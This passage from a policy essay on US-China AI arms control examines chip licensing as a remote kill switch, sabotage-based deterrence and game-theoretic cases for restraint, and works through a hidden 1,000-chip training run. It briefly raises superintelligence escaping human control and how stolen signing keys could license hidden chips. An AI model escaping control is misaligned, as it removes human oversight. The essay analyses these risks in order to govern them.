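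4. A counter records the chip's work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another.

The licence counts operations rather than time because an owner could tamper with an isolated chip's clock. A chip from the earlier example performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a week's allowance would be 2.4 × 10²⁰. The 87-day run on 40,000 chips would need 13 such licences for each chip, and a party could halt it by refusing any of the last 12. On a million chips the same run takes three and a half days, so one weekly licence would cover all of it. Large sites would therefore need licences that last a day or less.

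Article VII of the draft treaty would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely, but the accused government could veto the order. Licensing would reverse the default, as snapback did for sanctions on Iran. Chips would need both governments' signatures to keep running, so either government could stop them by withholding its signature.

The choice of key-holders, and how many of them must sign, determines how often chips are stopped for bad reasons. Suppose each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance each year of refusing to sign over something unrelated, such as a trade dispute. If two governments must both sign, the chance of a stoppage is about 10 per cent a year. If five must all sign, it is 23 per cent. If any three of the five are enough, it falls to about 0.1 per cent, but the United States could stop Chinese chips only if two other holders also refused. Those two would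 face the same pressures as members of any sanctions coalition.

Chips like this were not yet ready in 2026. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues used estimates from a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and others to suggest that controls able to resist a competent state that feared being caught would need two to five more years of development. Weaker versions might take only months. Adding the secure controls to existing chips could take another one or two years, which would put them in place between late 2028 and late 2032. Waiting for new chips to replace the old ones could take about four years instead.

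AI has advanced quickly since then, which could speed up both the design of such locks and attempts to break them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still says that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre. Until secure chips exist, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors at every site or have the chips switched off.

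A government could refuse licensing even if the technology worked, because a rival would be able to shut down part of its economy and perhaps its armed forces. It would also have to trust that the lock had no other hidden functions. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the features existed and publicly opposed kill switches. Under a mutual system, China would also have to put locks in its own chips and let Americans examine the designs. A thief who copied enough signing keys could license hidden chips, and the loss of a required key could stop legitimate chips from working.

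Negotiators could make refusing a licence less damaging by letting unlicensed chips run slowly instead of stopping, or by giving hospitals and power companies a reserve of licences. But the reserve would give developers a reason to disguise training as hospital work.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers already face what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this threat more predictable by clarifying the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

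Enforcement by sabotage avoids several of the failures in earlier cases. The attacker doesn't need a formal finding of a violation, so the violator can't protect itself by denying the violation or by having a patron block the finding. Successful sabotage would also be punitive in Iklé's sense, because the violator would lose months of work and possibly its hardware.

But it removes the safeguards against acting on bad evidence. Most first alarms in the earlier example of 200 data centres were false, so a state that acted on each one would mostly sabotage compliant sites. Governments would also have to agree on what provokes an attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI projects advance gradually, and a new training method may leave no sign visible to satellites.

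Sabotage may also only delay the violator. The cyberweapon Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its nuclear programme. An attack on an AI project would have to succeed before the developer copied the finished model elsewhere. The threat of sabotage would make states even less willing to admit inspectors.

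The draft treaty's Article XII permits much the same attacks, but adds inspectors, a complaints procedure and a promise not to retaliate. The inspectors would make mistakes less likely. The promise would probably do little to prevent retaliation, since a nuclear-armed government would decide how to respond after its data centre had been hit.

### Whether strong enforcement is needed

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to hold back as long as it believes its rival is doing the same. The paper argues that each leader would prefer that nobody built superintelligence if they understood that the race could cause a war, the loss of control over AI or the collapse of their own political systems.

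In the paper's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better if p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, so even poor verification might be enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were 9, p would have to be above 50 per cent. If it were 12, a state would race even if it were certain its rival was holding back, unless it expected a penalty of more than 2. Whether an agreement needs enforcement therefore depends on how valuable leaders think a lead would be.

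The paper also shows how fear can push a government to race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it convinced Washington that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent. The paper still relies on some enforcement, suggesting that the "specter" of conflict "may be enforcement enough", meaning that the threat of war would deter cheating even if no treaty mentioned it.

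In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that any agreement would restrain only the United States. They say American courts and agencies would enforce it at home, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They also think China wants limits because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. As precedents, they cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. They recommend that the United States develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and expertise.

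Dodge and Hochberg overstate the contrast between the two legal systems, though it has some basis. The United States was years late in applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to its companies. They also cite chip smuggling and Chinese use of American cloud services as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the same problems would weaken the export controls they prefer. Those controls would still have the advantage of not requiring China's agreement.

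A third group thinks an agreement could work between governments that distrust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state, much as *The Manhattan Trap* does. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them.

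These writers disagree partly about what a lead in AI would bring. Dodge and Hochberg think it would bring great economic and military power, so they see restraint as a serious loss. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape everyone's control, so being first would be worthless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a lead could be decisive, and that rivals would attack for that reason.

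The sources also disagree about what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides would keep talking despite accusations of AI theft. This shows more concern than a year earlier, but governments can discuss a danger without accepting limits on their own companies. Leaders who did accept limits would still care about their country's position relative to the other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place,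 and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries.

The two sides disagree about whether cheating can be hidden partly because they are discussing different activities. *The Manhattan Trap* says satellites could detect the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and that an inspector would have nothing to count. Both can be right, because training a frontier model takes far more equipment than misusing a finished one.

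Governments can start preparing before they settle these questions. IFP would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, and also use the US-China dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. But China might see the tighter controls as proof that the US was insincere in the dialogue.

### One hidden run under two systems

Suppose an American laboratory secretly trains a model on 1,000 H100 chips at an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 chips but are unsure whether the agencies could find 1,000. They estimate that 16 of these chips would take two years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 would take about 12 days. On day 10 an employee tells the Chinese government about the training, and the US government denies it.

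Under the draft treaty, China complains that day. The training run passes the limit on day 12, and Washington sends its formal denial on day 15. China asks for a challenge inspection, which would begin a day after the Council approved it, but Washington votes against it. Washington's vote also prevents the Council from finding a violation, so the treaty fails before anyone has tested the evidence. China can impose its own sanctions, but to stop the run it would have to attack a site in a nuclear-armed country on the word of one witness.

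Now suppose chips need licences from both governments, and the laboratory got them by claiming the chips were serving customers. China then refuses to sign more licences. With daily licences, the chips stop on day 11, just short of the limit, and with weekly licences they stop on day 14, at about 1.2 times the limit. Washington's denial doesn't keep the chips running, because China can refuse without proving anything.

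This system would fail in other cases. If the laboratory used older chips without locks, China's refusal to license them would have no effect. Even if every chip had a lock, the employee might not know the serial numbers, in which case China would have to refuse licences to the whole company or the whole country. Washington could refuse licences for Chinese chips the same day, and a dispute over 1,000 chips could shut down much of both countries' AI industries. To prevent that, the treaty could limit a refusal to the accused company and end it after ten days unless the company had kept inspectors out.
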